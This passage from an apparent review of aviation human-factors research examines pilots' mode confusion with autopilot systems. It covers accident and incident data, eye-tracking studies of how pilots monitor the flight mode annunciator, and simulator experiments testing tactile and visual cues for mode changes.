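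The recorder data established the heading but not which explanation was right. The voice recorder kept only about the last half hour of sound, so there is no recording of what the crew said or did about the switch near Alaska. It is also an inference, though a strong one, that the pilots believed the autopilot was following the programmed route, based on their radio reports and the absence of any sign of concern on the tape.

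In the first explanation, the crew omitted an action. In the second, they did what the procedure required and the switch was set to inertial navigation, but the autopilot still held the heading, so they mistook an armed mode for an active one. Under either explanation, the automation never did anything abrupt enough to make the pilots ask what it was doing. As far as the evidence shows, they were in mode confusion for hours without an automation surprise.

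### The FAA's reviews of 1996 and 2013

The crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya in 1994 and other accidents and incidents led the US regulator to study how crews work with the automation in large airliners. Its report, FAA (1996), identified poor awareness of autoflight modes as an important weakness. It attributed this to mode displays that were too easy to miss, indirect mode changes, the growing number of modes, and differences in mode names and behavior among aircraft types.

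*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a working group from regulators, airlines, manufacturers, unions and universities, updated that work. It draws on 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 ASRS reports, observations from 9,155 ordinary flights, and interviews with eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation. Sarter and Woods were both members, so the report is not fully independent of their earlier work, though most of its data are.

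The group found that mode confusion errors were still occurring. Some newer aircraft showed selected targets and modes on the pilots' main display, to draw their eyes away from the panel, and some airlines required pilots to call out every mode change. These measures had only partly succeeded. Some operators found the callouts burdensome and potentially distracting, and several thought they had emphasised modes so much that pilots paid too little attention to the flight path.

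The observations of ordinary flights came from an audit programme that puts trained observers in the cockpit. The group analysed more than 2,200 of their written accounts, choosing those in which the observer had rated the crew's use of automation as poor, marginal or outstanding. Pilots' use of modes contributed to more than 40 per cent of the poor or marginal ratings in climb and descent. Correct callouts and cross-checks did not always prevent confusion. The crews who avoided it did so by discussing beforehand what a mode would do, in more depth than their procedures required.

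Observers also saw pilots regularly drop to simpler modes such as vertical speed because the programmed path could not accommodate a controller's request. Sarter and Woods had described this movement between levels of automation two decades earlier. The same report cites a 2011 Boeing study in which 61 per cent of pilots said they had repeatedly had difficulty completing tasks with the flight management system during their first six months on their current aircraft. Only 25 per cent felt that their training had prepared them adequately.

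The switch to manual flight matters more in the accidents than in reports of surprises. More than 60 per cent of the 26 accidents involved errors in manual handling or flight control, including failures to fly by hand after the autopilot or autothrottle disconnected. Investigators judged that pilots were out of the control loop, and so unprepared to take over, in more than half of the accidents. Sarter and Woods may well be right that most surprises arise between automatic modes, but a larger share of the fatal outcomes depends on what happens when the pilot takes over.

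The count of mode errors in those accidents is less certain. The group says in its main text that mode selection errors occurred in 27 per cent, which would be seven accidents, but in an appendix it says that investigators identified only two. The appendix describes two errors, so the figure may refer to kinds of error, but the wording is unclear. The group also warns there that investigators may lack the data to recognise mode errors. An accident record can show where the aircraft went more easily than what its pilots believed about a mode.

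### How dangerous most surprises are

De Boer and Hurts doubt that automation surprises usually threaten safety. Fewer than 10 per cent of the surprises they reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state, a condition such as a wrong altitude or speed that reduces the margin of safety. They estimate that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years. One respondent reported damage to the aircraft.

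That result fits Trippe and Mauro's view that most such events are fairly benign, but it is weak evidence about the worst outcomes. One case of damage among 180 surprises is compatible with a true share from about one in 7,000 to about one in 30. The survey also could not include pilots killed in accidents, and the crew of Flight 007 would not have had a surprise to describe until it was too late. For frequent, minor events the survey is probably the best source, because it did not depend on pilots filing reports, though pilots who had a surprise to describe may have been more willing to respond.

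Pilots' explanations of their surprises are also uncertain. The Dutch pilots blamed a system malfunction for 63 per cent of their most recent surprises. *Models of Automation Surprise* takes this as a sign that the pilots had not understood the system, on the grounds that aircraft systems rarely fail. Trippe and Mauro attributed only 24 per cent of the surprises with a known trigger to the automation or another aircraft system, which partly supports that reading. But they had to rely on the pilots' accounts, which seldom included what maintenance staff later found. Reclassifying the malfunctions as misunderstandings also favours the main conclusion of *Models of Automation Surprise*, that surprises stem mostly from gaps in knowledge rather than misplaced trust, so the argument needs evidence from the aircraft as well as the pilots.

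### The missing denominators

None of these studies counted the mode changes that pilots followed without difficulty, so nobody can calculate how likely a given mode change is to confuse a crew, or compare one mode with another. The Dutch estimate of about one surprise every 110 flights comes closest, but a flight contains many mode changes. If a typical flight had, for illustration, twenty mode changes, the rate would be about one surprise in 2,200 changes. The vertical navigation mode heads Sarter and Woods's list, but that might be because pilots use it often, or because they use it in descents, which are difficult in any mode.

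Reports to ASRS have another problem, because no one knows what share of events pilots report. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that nearly 60 per cent of its ASRS reports involved an aircraft leaving its lateral course. These reports peaked in late 2005 and early 2006, when Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth were introducing new departure routes that relied on onboard navigation. They fell after the airports withdrew the routes to deal with the problems. Because the total includes this local problem, it is a poor measure of ordinary risk.

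Frequent small events also don't reliably predict accidents. A controller can see an aircraft drift sideways and correct it, but fewer people are watching for other errors. The group therefore rejected the usual view of accidents as the tip of an iceberg of similar incidents, at least for specific types of error.

Its observations from ordinary flights avoid part of the problem, because observers board a sample of flights whether or not anything goes wrong. For instance, they found aircraft malfunctions on about 20 per cent of flights, which provides a baseline for interpreting the malfunctions in accident reports. An equivalent baseline for modes would require observers to record every mode change and whether both pilots had expected it.

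## What simulator and eye-tracking studies show

Simulator studies let researchers count mode changes, a figure that field reports lack. If the researchers also record where pilots look, they can distinguish three failures that an incident report might describe in the same words: the pilot never looks at the mode display, looks at it without understanding it, or understands it only after the aircraft has done something unwanted.

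### Scenarios written to provoke surprises

After surveying Boeing 737-300 pilots, Sarter and Woods had twenty experienced airline pilots fly a scenario on a training simulator. The scenario contained many probes based on the kinds of surprise that pilots had described in the survey. Sarter and Woods call this kind of study a field experiment, in which researchers shape the situation but the participants are practitioners doing realistic work. The work is realistic because simplified laboratory tasks may leave out the problems that matter.

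The pilots could operate the flight management system in standard situations, but the experiment exposed weaknesses that would matter in unusual situations under time pressure, when pilots can lose track of modes or misjudge what the system will do. The same researchers later had Airbus A320 pilots complete a full simulated flight to see whether newer automation changed the problems. Mode errors and surprises still occurred, and pilots had more opportunities to intervene late or not at all, possibly because the A320's automation does more on its own.

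*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) mentions a 1995 experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The cockpit displays showed each change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

Results like these do not reveal whether the pilots never looked at the FMA or looked at it without understanding.

### Twenty Boeing 747 pilots on a flight to Los Angeles

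Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) used eye tracking to tell these explanations apart. In *What's it doing now?*, a talk for Boeing, Mumaw (2000) asked whether monitoring breaks down because pilots scan poorly or because they don't know what to expect from the system. The team had collected the data by then but had barely begun the analysis.

Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines took part, all of whom flew only the 747-400. Each flew for about an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator without motion, using real airline checklists. A researcher acted as the second pilot, and air traffic control instructions came from another location. The team recorded the pilots' actions and eye movements, and tested their understanding of the automation after the flight.

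The flight contained about ten staged events. For example, a late runway change erased the take-off speeds from the computer, and controllers steered the aircraft off its programmed route, so the pilot had to return to the navigation modes. Two kinds of event tested mode awareness most directly.

Three times, the researchers made the FMA display a mode that would not normally appear at that point in the flight, without changing the aircraft's behaviour. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a review for the FAA, reports that between 10 and 12 pilots looked at the FMA each time. Only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that the mode was inappropriate.

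The other event involved the vertical navigation mode. Partway through the flight the pilot had to enter a new cruise altitude in the computer, which put the system into a submode labelled VNAV ALT. In this submode the aircraft does not start down at the computed point unless the pilot takes an extra step. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only four of the twenty pilots made sure the aircraft was in the right submode, VNAV PTH, before that point. Nine others looked at the label VNAV ALT and did nothing.

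| Event | Did not look at the mode | Looked but did not notice or act | Noticed or corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False mode on the FMA (each of three occasions) | 8 to 10 pilots | 9 to 12 pilots | None, or one |
| VNAV ALT before the descent | 7 pilots | 9 pilots | 4 pilots |

The left-hand column is twenty minus the counts in the other columns, so it may include pilots whose eyes the equipment failed to track.

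The false modes are weaker evidence than they seem, because a pilot who saw an odd label while the aircraft flew exactly as intended had some reason to trust the aircraft, and ignoring the label did no harm. This reasoning does not apply to VNAV ALT. Until the descent point, the aircraft was level at its cruise altitude, as it should have been, and its airspeed looked normal. Only the mode label showed that the aircraft would not start down.

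Eye-tracking studies repeatedly find that pilots prefer raw data, such as altitude, airspeed and attitude, to the mode labels. The main weakness of this habit is that raw data, though excellent evidence of what the aircraft is doing now, can be useless for predicting what it will do next.

### When pilots do not look

The 747 pilots looked at the FMA 2.5 per cent of the time on average. Their glances at it lasted 0.40 seconds, against 0.60 seconds for other instruments on the same display. If that share applies to the whole hour, each pilot looked at the FMA for about 90 seconds, in about 225 glances, or one every 16 seconds. The FAA suggests highlighting a new mode briefly, for example for ten seconds. A pilot who glanced at the FMA every 16 seconds would miss the highlight on more than a third of the changes. This is a rough estimate, because real glances are not evenly spaced.

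Other researchers have measured higher shares. Huettig and colleagues (1999) tracked the eyes of the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft by hand or through the autopilot, in an Airbus A340 simulator. This pilot spent 4.7 per cent of the looking time on the FMA. Dill and Young's *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck* uses recordings of ten airline crews during more than 230 simulated approaches at NASA. At least one of the two pilots was looking at the FMA for about 12 per cent of the time, so each looked at it for an average of between 6 and 12 per cent of the time. Dill and Young warn against comparing such figures closely, because the cockpits, tasks and pilots' training differed.

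A small share is not in itself a failing, because the FMA holds a few words that seldom change and pilots do not need to watch it the way they watch a moving altitude scale. The important question is whether they look when the words change.

Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) measured how often two-pilot crews checked mode changes, 247 of them made by the pilots and 171 by the automation. According to Sarter's summary of the results, pilots looked at the new mode within ten seconds in 47 per cent of cases, after ten to twenty seconds in another 13 per cent, and never in the remaining 40 per cent. The results did not differ significantly between changes caused by the pilot and those caused by the automation.

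Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens likewise concluded that pilots often fail to check modes they have selected themselves and also miss automatic changes. It is a little surprising that the two cases don't differ, since a pilot who has just pressed a button knows that something should have changed. But that pilot may feel sure of the result and see no reason to check.

The 40 per cent probably counts each pilot separately. The pilot flying checked 56 per cent of the changes, and the other pilot, whose job is to monitor, checked 65 per cent. They therefore missed 44 and 35 per cent respectively, an average of 39.5. The share of changes that both pilots missed matters more for safety. That share would be about 15 per cent if the two pilots' lapses were unrelated, and 35 per cent if the monitoring pilot missed only changes that the pilot flying also missed.

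Dill and Young compared the ten seconds around each autopilot mode change with the rest of the flight. Pilots looked at the FMA slightly less often around the changes, so the changes do not seem to have drawn their eyes. However, half of each window came before the change, which could hide a modest rise in looking just after it. They found no significant effect on the safety of these flights. They also point out that a pilot who glances at the FMA regularly can recognise a change only by remembering the previous label. Andre and Degani objected to the same reliance on memory in the cruise control.

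### Where the 30 to 40 per cent figure comes from

A similar number has circulated in the industry since before Björklund and colleagues published theirs. On Boeing aircraft, a green box appears briefly around a new mode on the FMA. According to Rosenkrans, Boeing researchers Daniel Boorman and Randall Mumaw wrote in a 2004 paper for a conference in Toulouse that "30–40 percent of these changes go undetected". The quoted passage attributes the figure to "Boeing research" but doesn't give the number of pilots, the type of flight or a definition of "undetected".

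Mumaw also worked on the 747 study, whose data the team had collected by February 2000. The figure may therefore come from that experiment, though this is a guess based on the people and the dates. The figure is close to the 40 per cent of changes that the crews in Björklund's study never checked, but checking a change is not the same as detecting it. The true share of undetected changes could be higher, since most of the 747 pilots who looked at a false mode did not notice anything wrong with it, or lower, since a pilot can learn of a change from a colleague or from the way the aircraft responds. The figure is best treated as a rough indication that pilots miss a large minority of highlighted changes.

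### Two pilots watching the same displays

Airlines rely on the second pilot to catch what the first one misses. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tested whether the two divide the work of monitoring. He recruited 17 Boeing 737 crews from two UK airlines, which also paid for the research. Each crew flew four comparable arrivals into London Heathrow in a full-motion simulator, with each pilot taking both roles, with and without the autopilot. Jarvis analysed 375 seconds of each flight:

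| Seconds spent looking at the display | Autopilot off | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude display, pilot flying | 212.8 | 47.8 |
| Attitude display, pilot monitoring | 58.5 | 39.8 |
| Navigation display, pilot flying | 18.0 | 52.5 |
| Navigation display, pilot monitoring | 36.3 | 50.5 |

The attitude display shows whether the aircraft is pitching or banking. With the autopilot on, the pilot flying looked at it less than a quarter as much as when flying by hand, and the monitoring pilot also looked at it less. The two pilots did not differ significantly in how long they looked at each display while the autopilot was on. Jarvis calls this "parallel monitoring" and suggests that some accidents that investigators blamed on inadequate monitoring may have happened because both pilots were actively monitoring the same places.

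Jarvis's totals over six minutes show that the pilots gave similar amounts of attention to the same displays, but not that they looked at them at the same moments, because two pilots who alternated perfectly would produce the same totals. He also concentrated on the attitude and navigation displays rather than the FMA. Still, if pilots' attention to modes followed a similar pattern, the share of changes that both miss would be closer to 35 per cent than to 15.

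Jarvis's explanation for the shift also applies to modes. He uses a model in which people are more likely to look at something if it stands out (salience), is likely to show new information (expectancy) or shows useful information (value), and less likely if looking at it takes effort. The attitude display looks the same whether the autopilot is on or off, but with the autopilot on it seldom shows anything that calls for action. After thousands of such flights, pilots come to expect little from it. The UK regulator tells pilots to monitor the instruments as if they were flying by hand, which Jarvis concludes is unrealistic. By the same reasoning, pilots will probably pay less attention to an FMA that nearly always shows what they expect.

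### Requiring pilots to say the mode aloud

Some airlines require mode callouts, which are meant to make one pilot look at the FMA and tell the other what it shows. The crews that Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker observed relied little on the FMA and did not always make the required callouts. A rule about what to say when the mode changes cannot help a pilot who has not noticed the change. Callouts therefore work best for changes that pilots already expect.

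Airlines had used a similar measure for altitude. They assigned monitoring pilots to make callouts as the aircraft approached or left an assigned altitude, but accidents involving lapses in monitoring continued (Casner and Schooler, 2015, *Vigilance impossible*). Casner and Schooler found that pilots' minds sometimes wander. Pilots may be able to stay focused when they expect a short, important period of monitoring, but they can't prepare this way for a mode change that comes without warning.

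The Air Transport Association, which represented US airlines, advised pilots to scan the FMA deliberately to find out which modes are active, instead of looking only to confirm a selection they have just made. This advice suits automatic changes better than a callout rule does, but pilots would have to keep scanning through long stretches in which nothing changes. The research that Mumaw and Billman review suggests that even 15 minutes of sustained attention can lower performance.

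### When pilots look without understanding

Most of the 747 pilots who missed VNAV ALT had looked at it. Mumaw and Billman suggest that the pilots may not have taken in which submode the label named, or may have read it correctly without knowing how that submode behaves.

A small experiment by Diez and colleagues (2001) supports the possibility that pilots do not take in the mode's name. Five Boeing 777 pilots flew two scenarios on a desktop simulator of a 747-400, and the researchers stopped them six times to ask what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude, airspeed, engine power and position well. They usually knew that some pitch or thrust mode was active but could not say which one, especially when it was a submode of vertical navigation. They tended to look 200 to 300 milliseconds longer at indications they later recalled correctly. That difference is considerable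 compared with the 747 pilots' average FMA glance of 0.40 seconds, but five pilots are too few to establish a threshold.

Researchers disagree on whether brief glances at the FMA are a problem. Dill and Young think pilots need little time to read it because its contents are simple, and glances longer than eight seconds were rare in their study. Sarter also mentions this explanation, but adds that pilots may keep their glances short because they rely on raw data instead. The VNAV ALT results suggest that a label can be easy to read but hard to interpret, since the pilot has to remember what it means for a descent that may be half an hour away.

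Pilots can also fail to look because they do not understand the system. Mumaw argued in his 2000 talk that monitoring depends closely on knowledge of how the system behaves. A pilot who does not know that entering a cruise altitude can change the vertical mode has no reason to check the FMA afterward. Training on what the modes do might improve where pilots look as well as how they interpret what they see.

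In *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues had nineteen first officers monitor a captain who was secretly working with the researchers and made scripted mistakes. He asked, for example, for a flap setting at about 190 knots when its limit was 170. The first officers who handled these problems well seemed to look more at the displays relevant to each problem, moving between the flight display and the navigation display as the task required. Zaal and colleagues therefore question whether airlines can teach monitoring as a fixed pattern of eye movements.

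### What eye tracking can and cannot detect

Mumaw and Billman recommend eye tracking as one measure among several because it records only the first step in a pilot's response. The pilot has to look at an indication, become aware of it, understand it, foresee its consequences and then act. Any of these steps can fail, and an eye tracker cannot detect failures after the first.

Eye tracking can also overstate or understate a pilot's awareness. A pilot may be looking at the FMA while thinking about a holiday or working out a complicated radio instruction. People concentrating on a task can also fail to see something in plain view. In a well-known experiment, almost half the people following part of the action in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. Mumaw and Billman believe something similar happened before the crash of Spanair Flight 5022, when a visual check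 did not reveal that the flaps were in the wrong position for take-off.

The NASA simulator flights contained a case of this kind. In some of them, another aircraft converged on the crew's path and appeared on the navigation display. In 13 of these flights, neither pilot mentioned the intruder until late in the approach, if at all. Dill and Young found that at least one pilot was looking at the navigation display about 27 per cent of the time during the conflicts, in looks averaging 3.5 to 4 seconds. That should have been long enough to see the other aircraft. However, they inferred from the lack of comment that the pilots had not noticed it, and a pilot may notice something without mentioning it.

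A pilot can also be aware of something without looking directly at it. Peripheral vision can pick up movement, such as a fast-changing airspeed scale or the other pilot's hand reaching for a knob. Mumaw and Billman note that pilots will often then turn and look, but the eye tracker does not record what prompted them. This limitation matters less for the FMA than for moving indications, because a pilot can hardly read a small label with peripheral vision. A flash or a box around the label might still attract attention, which is one reason researchers have tested stronger cues.

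Mumaw and Billman's remedy is to combine eye tracking with other evidence. Researchers can watch whether the pilot takes the right action, listen to what the crew say to each other, pause the flight to ask questions, or test the pilot's knowledge afterwards. They regard appropriate action as perhaps the best single test, because a pilot who changes VNAV ALT to VNAV PTH in time has probably completed all the earlier steps. However, a pilot might do the right thing out of habit without understanding why.

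Some researchers hope to build cockpits that respond to pilots' eye movements. PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* describes a program that could tell the pilot flying from the pilot monitoring with 97 per cent accuracy, mainly by how often and how long each looked at a tracking task. A cockpit with such a program might take over radio calls from a pilot who seemed overloaded. But it is far easier to identify a pilot's role from eye movements than to tell whether the pilot knows the current mode. A system that shifted tasks because of a wrong inference could surprise the pilot with another change of control.

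### When pilots understand too late

Many of the 747 pilots whose aircraft did not descend noticed the problem from the aircraft's behavior rather than from the display. They expressed surprise and did not understand why it had stayed level. A crew at cruise altitude has time to recover, but the aircraft is then above its planned path and has to descend more steeply.

The same delay matters more close to a target altitude. The crews in Björklund's study checked 13 per cent of mode changes ten to twenty seconds late. An aircraft climbing at 4,000 feet per minute, the rate at which the MD-88 climbed through its assigned altitude, gains roughly 670 to 1,330 feet in that time. A researcher who records only whether a pilot eventually noticed the change would count such a check as a success.

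In the NASA experiment, crews in seven of the 13 flights dealt with the conflict only below 450 feet, after the aircraft ahead had landed. They had noticed the hazard by the time they had to act, but they could have learned of it much earlier from the navigation display.

Zaal and colleagues counted one first officer as successful in a borderline case. The first officer told the captain that it was too early for the flap setting and waited a few seconds, but then moved the lever slightly too soon, and the aircraft briefly exceeded the limit. Scoring this as a success was reasonable for a study of monitoring, but it shows how much a simple success-or-failure score can leave out about timing.

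### Small samples and staged events

Most of these experiments involved twenty pilots or fewer. When 16 out of 20 pilots fail to correct a mode, the true failure rate among similar pilots in the same situation could plausibly be between about 56 and 94 per cent. The study is strong evidence that the problem is common in that situation, but it gives only a rough estimate of the rate. The results for the three false modes are no more precise, because the same twenty pilots saw all of them.

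The results also depend heavily on which event the researchers stage. In one of the NASA scenarios, an aircraft on a parallel approach broke off its landing and turned across the crew's path, and six of the seven crews never mentioned it. In another, an aircraft converged early in the approach, and nine of ten crews noticed. A combined rate mostly reflects how often the researchers ran each scenario. Dill and Young suggest that some crews may have taken the intruder for a quirk of the simulation, which a pilot would be much less likely to do on a real flight.

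Other features of the experiment probably affected failure rates in opposite directions. The 747 pilots faced about ten difficulties in an hour, far more than on an ordinary flight, and a researcher sat in the other seat, so they had no ordinary colleague to point out mistakes. Both probably raised their failure rates. But the rates were probably lowered because the pilots knew that researchers were watching them and did not have to stay alert through a long, uneventful night flight. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

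Pilots also miss annunciated mode changes on real flights. Rosenkrans quotes the captain of a Boeing 737-700 that flew into another aircraft's wake during a climbing turn in December 2007. The turbulence changed the roll mode from one that follows the selected heading to one that holds the bank the pilot last set with the control wheel, and neither pilot noticed. The aircraft turned about 70 degrees past its assigned heading before a controller intervened.

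## Experiments on cues that make a mode change noticeable

The pilots who flew into another aircraft's wake in 2007 did not notice the new roll mode on their display. One remedy is a stronger signal when the mode changes. Since the late 1990s, researchers have tested vibrations, lights and coloured borders as signals, usually without altering the underlying mode logic.

### Why a change of label is easy to miss

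A pilot looking at the altitude scale sees the FMA only with peripheral vision, which responds mainly to movement and sudden changes in brightness. When one short word replaces another, there is almost no movement or change in brightness, so the pilot gets very little signal.

Psychologists call the failure to notice even a large change "change blindness". *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) combined 25 simulator studies of unexpected events. Pilots missed 39 per cent of the events inside the cockpit and 29 per cent of those visible through the window. An earlier surprise in the same experiment seemed to put pilots on guard for events outside, and they missed 23 per cent of these instead of 50. Inside the cockpit, they missed 41 per cent whether or not they had already been surprised.

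These events included warning lights and weather alerts, so the miss rates are not specific to mode changes. They do suggest that lighting up an indicator is not enough to ensure that pilots notice it. Wickens and colleagues predicted the miss rates fairly well with a computer model based on the four factors Jarvis used. Pilots by definition do not expect the mode changes that surprise them, so salience is the easiest factor for a designer to improve.

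The case for using other senses comes from multiple-resource theory, which holds that two tasks interfere less when they use different senses. Pilots already use central vision for their instruments and hearing for the radio and alarms. Sarter, in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, argues that touch and peripheral vision have spare capacity. She adds that designers had removed some of the few such cues in older cockpits without thoroughly studying the effects. One remaining cue is the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall.

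### A vibration at the wrist

*Good vibrations* (Sklar and Sarter, 1999) compared the existing FMA, a vibration, and both together as ways of announcing an uncommanded mode change. Twenty-one flight instructors, seven in each group, flew a desktop simulator of a modern airliner. The vibration came from a small device worn like a wristwatch and sold to people with impaired sight or hearing. Buzzes on the inner and outer wrist signaled different kinds of mode change.

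The instructors had to detect the mode changes while doing other work. At the easiest level the autopilot flew the aircraft, and at the hardest they had to manage the automation. They also had to report other events, such as nearby traffic.

*Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (Ohio State University, 2000) reports that instructors who relied on the FMA noticed 83 per cent of the changes, while the two groups given the vibration noticed nearly all of them. Instructors usually responded about one second sooner with the vibration. In one case it cut the time from about five seconds to two, and at the rate the MD-88 was climbing in Palmer's incident, the aircraft would gain 200 feet in that difference. The vibration helped most when the instructors were busiest, and they did no worse on their other visual tasks. They misidentified only seven of the 168 changes presented by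 touch.

The comparison is encouraging but probably overstates the wristband's benefit. The instructors averaged little more than 600 flight hours and knew that detecting mode changes was part of their task. Even those with only the FMA noticed 83 per cent of the changes, whereas the airline crews that Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker observed never checked 40 per cent. An instructor expecting a buzz is also more likely to feel it than an airline pilot four hours into a flight.

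Some instructors missed vibrations while using the arm that wore the device, for example to move a control. This is a serious limitation because pilots often have a hand on the panel or the control column when modes change. Vibration from the aircraft might also mask the signal.

In service, designers would also have to decide which mode changes should trigger a buzz. Altitude capture occurs without a pilot command at that moment, but pilots normally expect it. If the wristband buzzed for every automatic change, most signals would be routine. Limiting it to surprising changes would require a way for the computer to determine what the pilot expected.

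### Lights at the edge of vision

Nikolic and Sarter (2001), in *Peripheral visual feedback*, ran a similar simulator study of visual cues. One group of instructors had a more conspicuous version of the FMA, and another had a strip of light across the bottom of both monitors. The colour of the light indicated which of two kinds of mode change had occurred. Pilots noticed more mode changes and responded faster with either design than with the existing FMA. Neither design interfered with their other visual tasks more than the existing FMA did.

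The peripheral lights were less effective than the vibration when pilots were busy. Sarter reports that instructors managing the automation detected almost every change by touch but still missed a considerable number with the lights. The two cues were tested in separate studies, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison. The lights were better at showing pilots which change had occurred, with only one misidentification in 576 changes, though missed changes could not count as misidentifications.

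A follow-up by Orr, Nikolic and Sarter (2001) found one reason for the misses. People were significantly worse at detecting a light that came on among moving objects of a similar colour, and modern cockpit displays are full of such objects. The green box that Boeing draws around a new mode has the same weakness, because the active modes inside and beside it are also green. Heavy workload and stress can also narrow the field in which people notice things, although this seems to affect pilots less than others because they are practised at dividing their attention among displays.

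### Green borders around the flight data

Pilots look at airspeed, altitude and heading far more than at the FMA, so researchers at Cranfield University in England tried putting the cue around those values. Their modified Boeing 777 display keeps the FMA but adds a green border around each value while the automation is controlling it. The border remains until control changes, unlike the usual highlight, which lasts ten seconds.

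The 2013 crash of a Boeing 777 at San Francisco helped motivate this design. The crew missed or misread several mode changes on a clear-weather approach, and the aircraft hit the sea wall short of the runway. To tell whether the automation is controlling airspeed on the 777, a pilot has to read the autothrust label and remember that "HOLD" and "THR" mean autothrust is engaged but not controlling speed. The pilot then has to check whether the pitch mode is controlling speed and whether the autopilot is on. The border combines all this into one indication.

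The first trial had 20 participants, 12 qualified pilots and 8 aerospace engineers. They watched five scenarios with the old and new displays and called out changes in speed, altitude and mode. With the borders, their individual looks were shorter and they rated their workload lower, but their pupil size, which increases with effort, did not differ significantly. The experimenters recorded the mode callouts but published results only for gaze, pupil size and workload, so the trial does not show whether participants missed fewer changes with the borders.

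Shorter looks may mean that people understood the display faster, but Diez and colleagues found that pilots looked longer at the indications they later remembered. The borders also made little difference in the scenario with the lowest workload. Professional pilots liked the idea but criticised how it was carried out, and the engineers adapted to it better.

*Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (Li, Horn and colleagues, 2020) did measure detection. Twenty participants with between 40 and 11,000 flight hours watched a recorded approach to Gatwick with both displays, again calling out speeds, altitudes and changes on the FMA. The approach included mode changes that pilots were unlikely to anticipate. On average, participants called out 3.5 mode changes without the borders and 4.8 with them. If each altered field on the FMA counts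 as one change, the approach contained six, and the share noticed rose from about 58 to 80 per cent.

The significance level printed for this result, .023, does not match the test statistic beside it, which corresponds to a value far below .001, so correcting the error strengthens the finding. With the borders, participants also took more but shorter looks and rated mental demand at 51 out of 100, compared with 58 without them.

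The results still call for caution because participants watched a video and could not act on what they noticed. They were told to report that a mode label had changed, whether or not they understood it. Each sample of 20 included someone with 11,000 flight hours, so some participants may also have taken part in the earlier trial, and the two results may not be independent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a conspicuous border could distract pilots from other information, and that the new display might confuse pilots used to the old one.

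In a case like San Francisco, the warning would be a border that disappears. The average number of callouts doesn't show whether participants noticed disappearing borders as often as new ones. This experiment is the only one in the group from 2020 or later, and it doesn't replicate the studies of wrist vibration or peripheral lights because it tested a different cue.

### When one vibration hides another

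Change blindness also occurs in touch. Much of the research concerns drones, because operators who control several at once have more to watch than they can manage. *Tactile and Crossmodal Change Blindness and its Implications for Display Design* (Lu, 2014) reports that each drone then needed two or three operators, and that the US military eventually wanted one operator to control up to ten drones.

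In *Tactile Change Blindness in an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control Task*, Lu and Sarter had 20 students act as drone operators, each watching nine video feeds. Each wore a vest and belt with vibrating devices on the back, arranged to match the layout of the feeds. One location would pulse, and the student had to report whether the vibration became stronger, which indicated a distant target. Every student had reached at least 90 per cent accuracy in training.

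In some trials, all or some of the devices gave a burst of vibration at the same time as the change. The experimenters told the students that the bursts were static. Without bursts, the students detected 85 per cent of the changes when this was their only task, and 96 per cent when they also had to search the video for soldiers and tanks. With a burst from all the devices they detected 48 per cent, and with a burst from some of them 52 per cent.

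This is limited evidence against a wristband, because the students had to detect a stronger pulse in an ongoing vibration, while Sklar and Sarter's instructors only had to feel a vibration start. The result applies more directly to designs that vibrate continuously to show the current mode, and to any tactile cue in a vehicle that shakes. Lu and Sarter also cite experiments in which pressing a button or turning a steering wheel made people miss changes in vibration, much as the instructors missed buzzes when their arms were busy.

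The bursts did not affect how well the students detected brightness changes in the video feeds, so giving the same signal by touch and by sight should protect it against disturbances that affect only touch. The students also detected vibrations just as well when the screen flickered, but this is less informative because the flicker did not make them miss visual changes either.

### Noticing a cue without knowing what it means

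A buzz on the wrist alerts the pilot that something has changed. Sklar and Sarter's participants had to distinguish only two kinds of change, but a typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes, according to a Boeing report quoted in AeroSafety World (2008). More complex signals could carry more information, but people might misread them.

Hameed, Ferris and colleagues (2009), in *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues*, tested such cues with 30 engineering students. The students checked sums on a screen while signals alerted them that a simulated water system needed attention. The signal was either a green light flashing above the sums or a vibration on one of three fingers. Its location showed which part of the system needed work, its speed showed how important the task was, and its length showed how long the task would take. In the comparison condition,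 an exclamation mark appeared on a small icon.

Students noticed 99.2 per cent of the flashes and of the vibrations, but only 83.3 per cent of the exclamation marks. They correctly identified the location 95.1 per cent of the time, the importance 88.2 per cent and the duration 83.1 per cent, but all three together only 70.7 per cent of the time. Multiplying the three rates gives 69.7 per cent, so the errors were almost independent, and each further piece of information reduced the chance of a fully correct reading.

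The code had 18 combinations, fewer than the modes on a typical airliner. The students had only a short training session, and pilots who used such a code every day would probably do better. But pilots use the FMA every day, and nine of the Boeing 747 pilots looked at the label VNAV ALT and did nothing. A cue that draws more attention to that label would help the seven who did not look at it, but probably not those nine.

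Even so, students generally acted sensibly on what they understood. They switched to the water task for 93 per cent of high-importance signals and 1 per cent of low-importance ones, as instructed. Most wrong switches came from misreading the signal. This favours simple cues that convey one important distinction, such as whether the change needs attention now.

Garmin's displays already do this to some extent. If the system loses the sensor or navigation data that a mode needs, it drops to a basic mode and shows a flashing amber annunciation instead of the usual reversed colours. This distinguishes a failure from a normal change, but the pilot still has to know what the basic mode will do.

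### The cost of demanding attention

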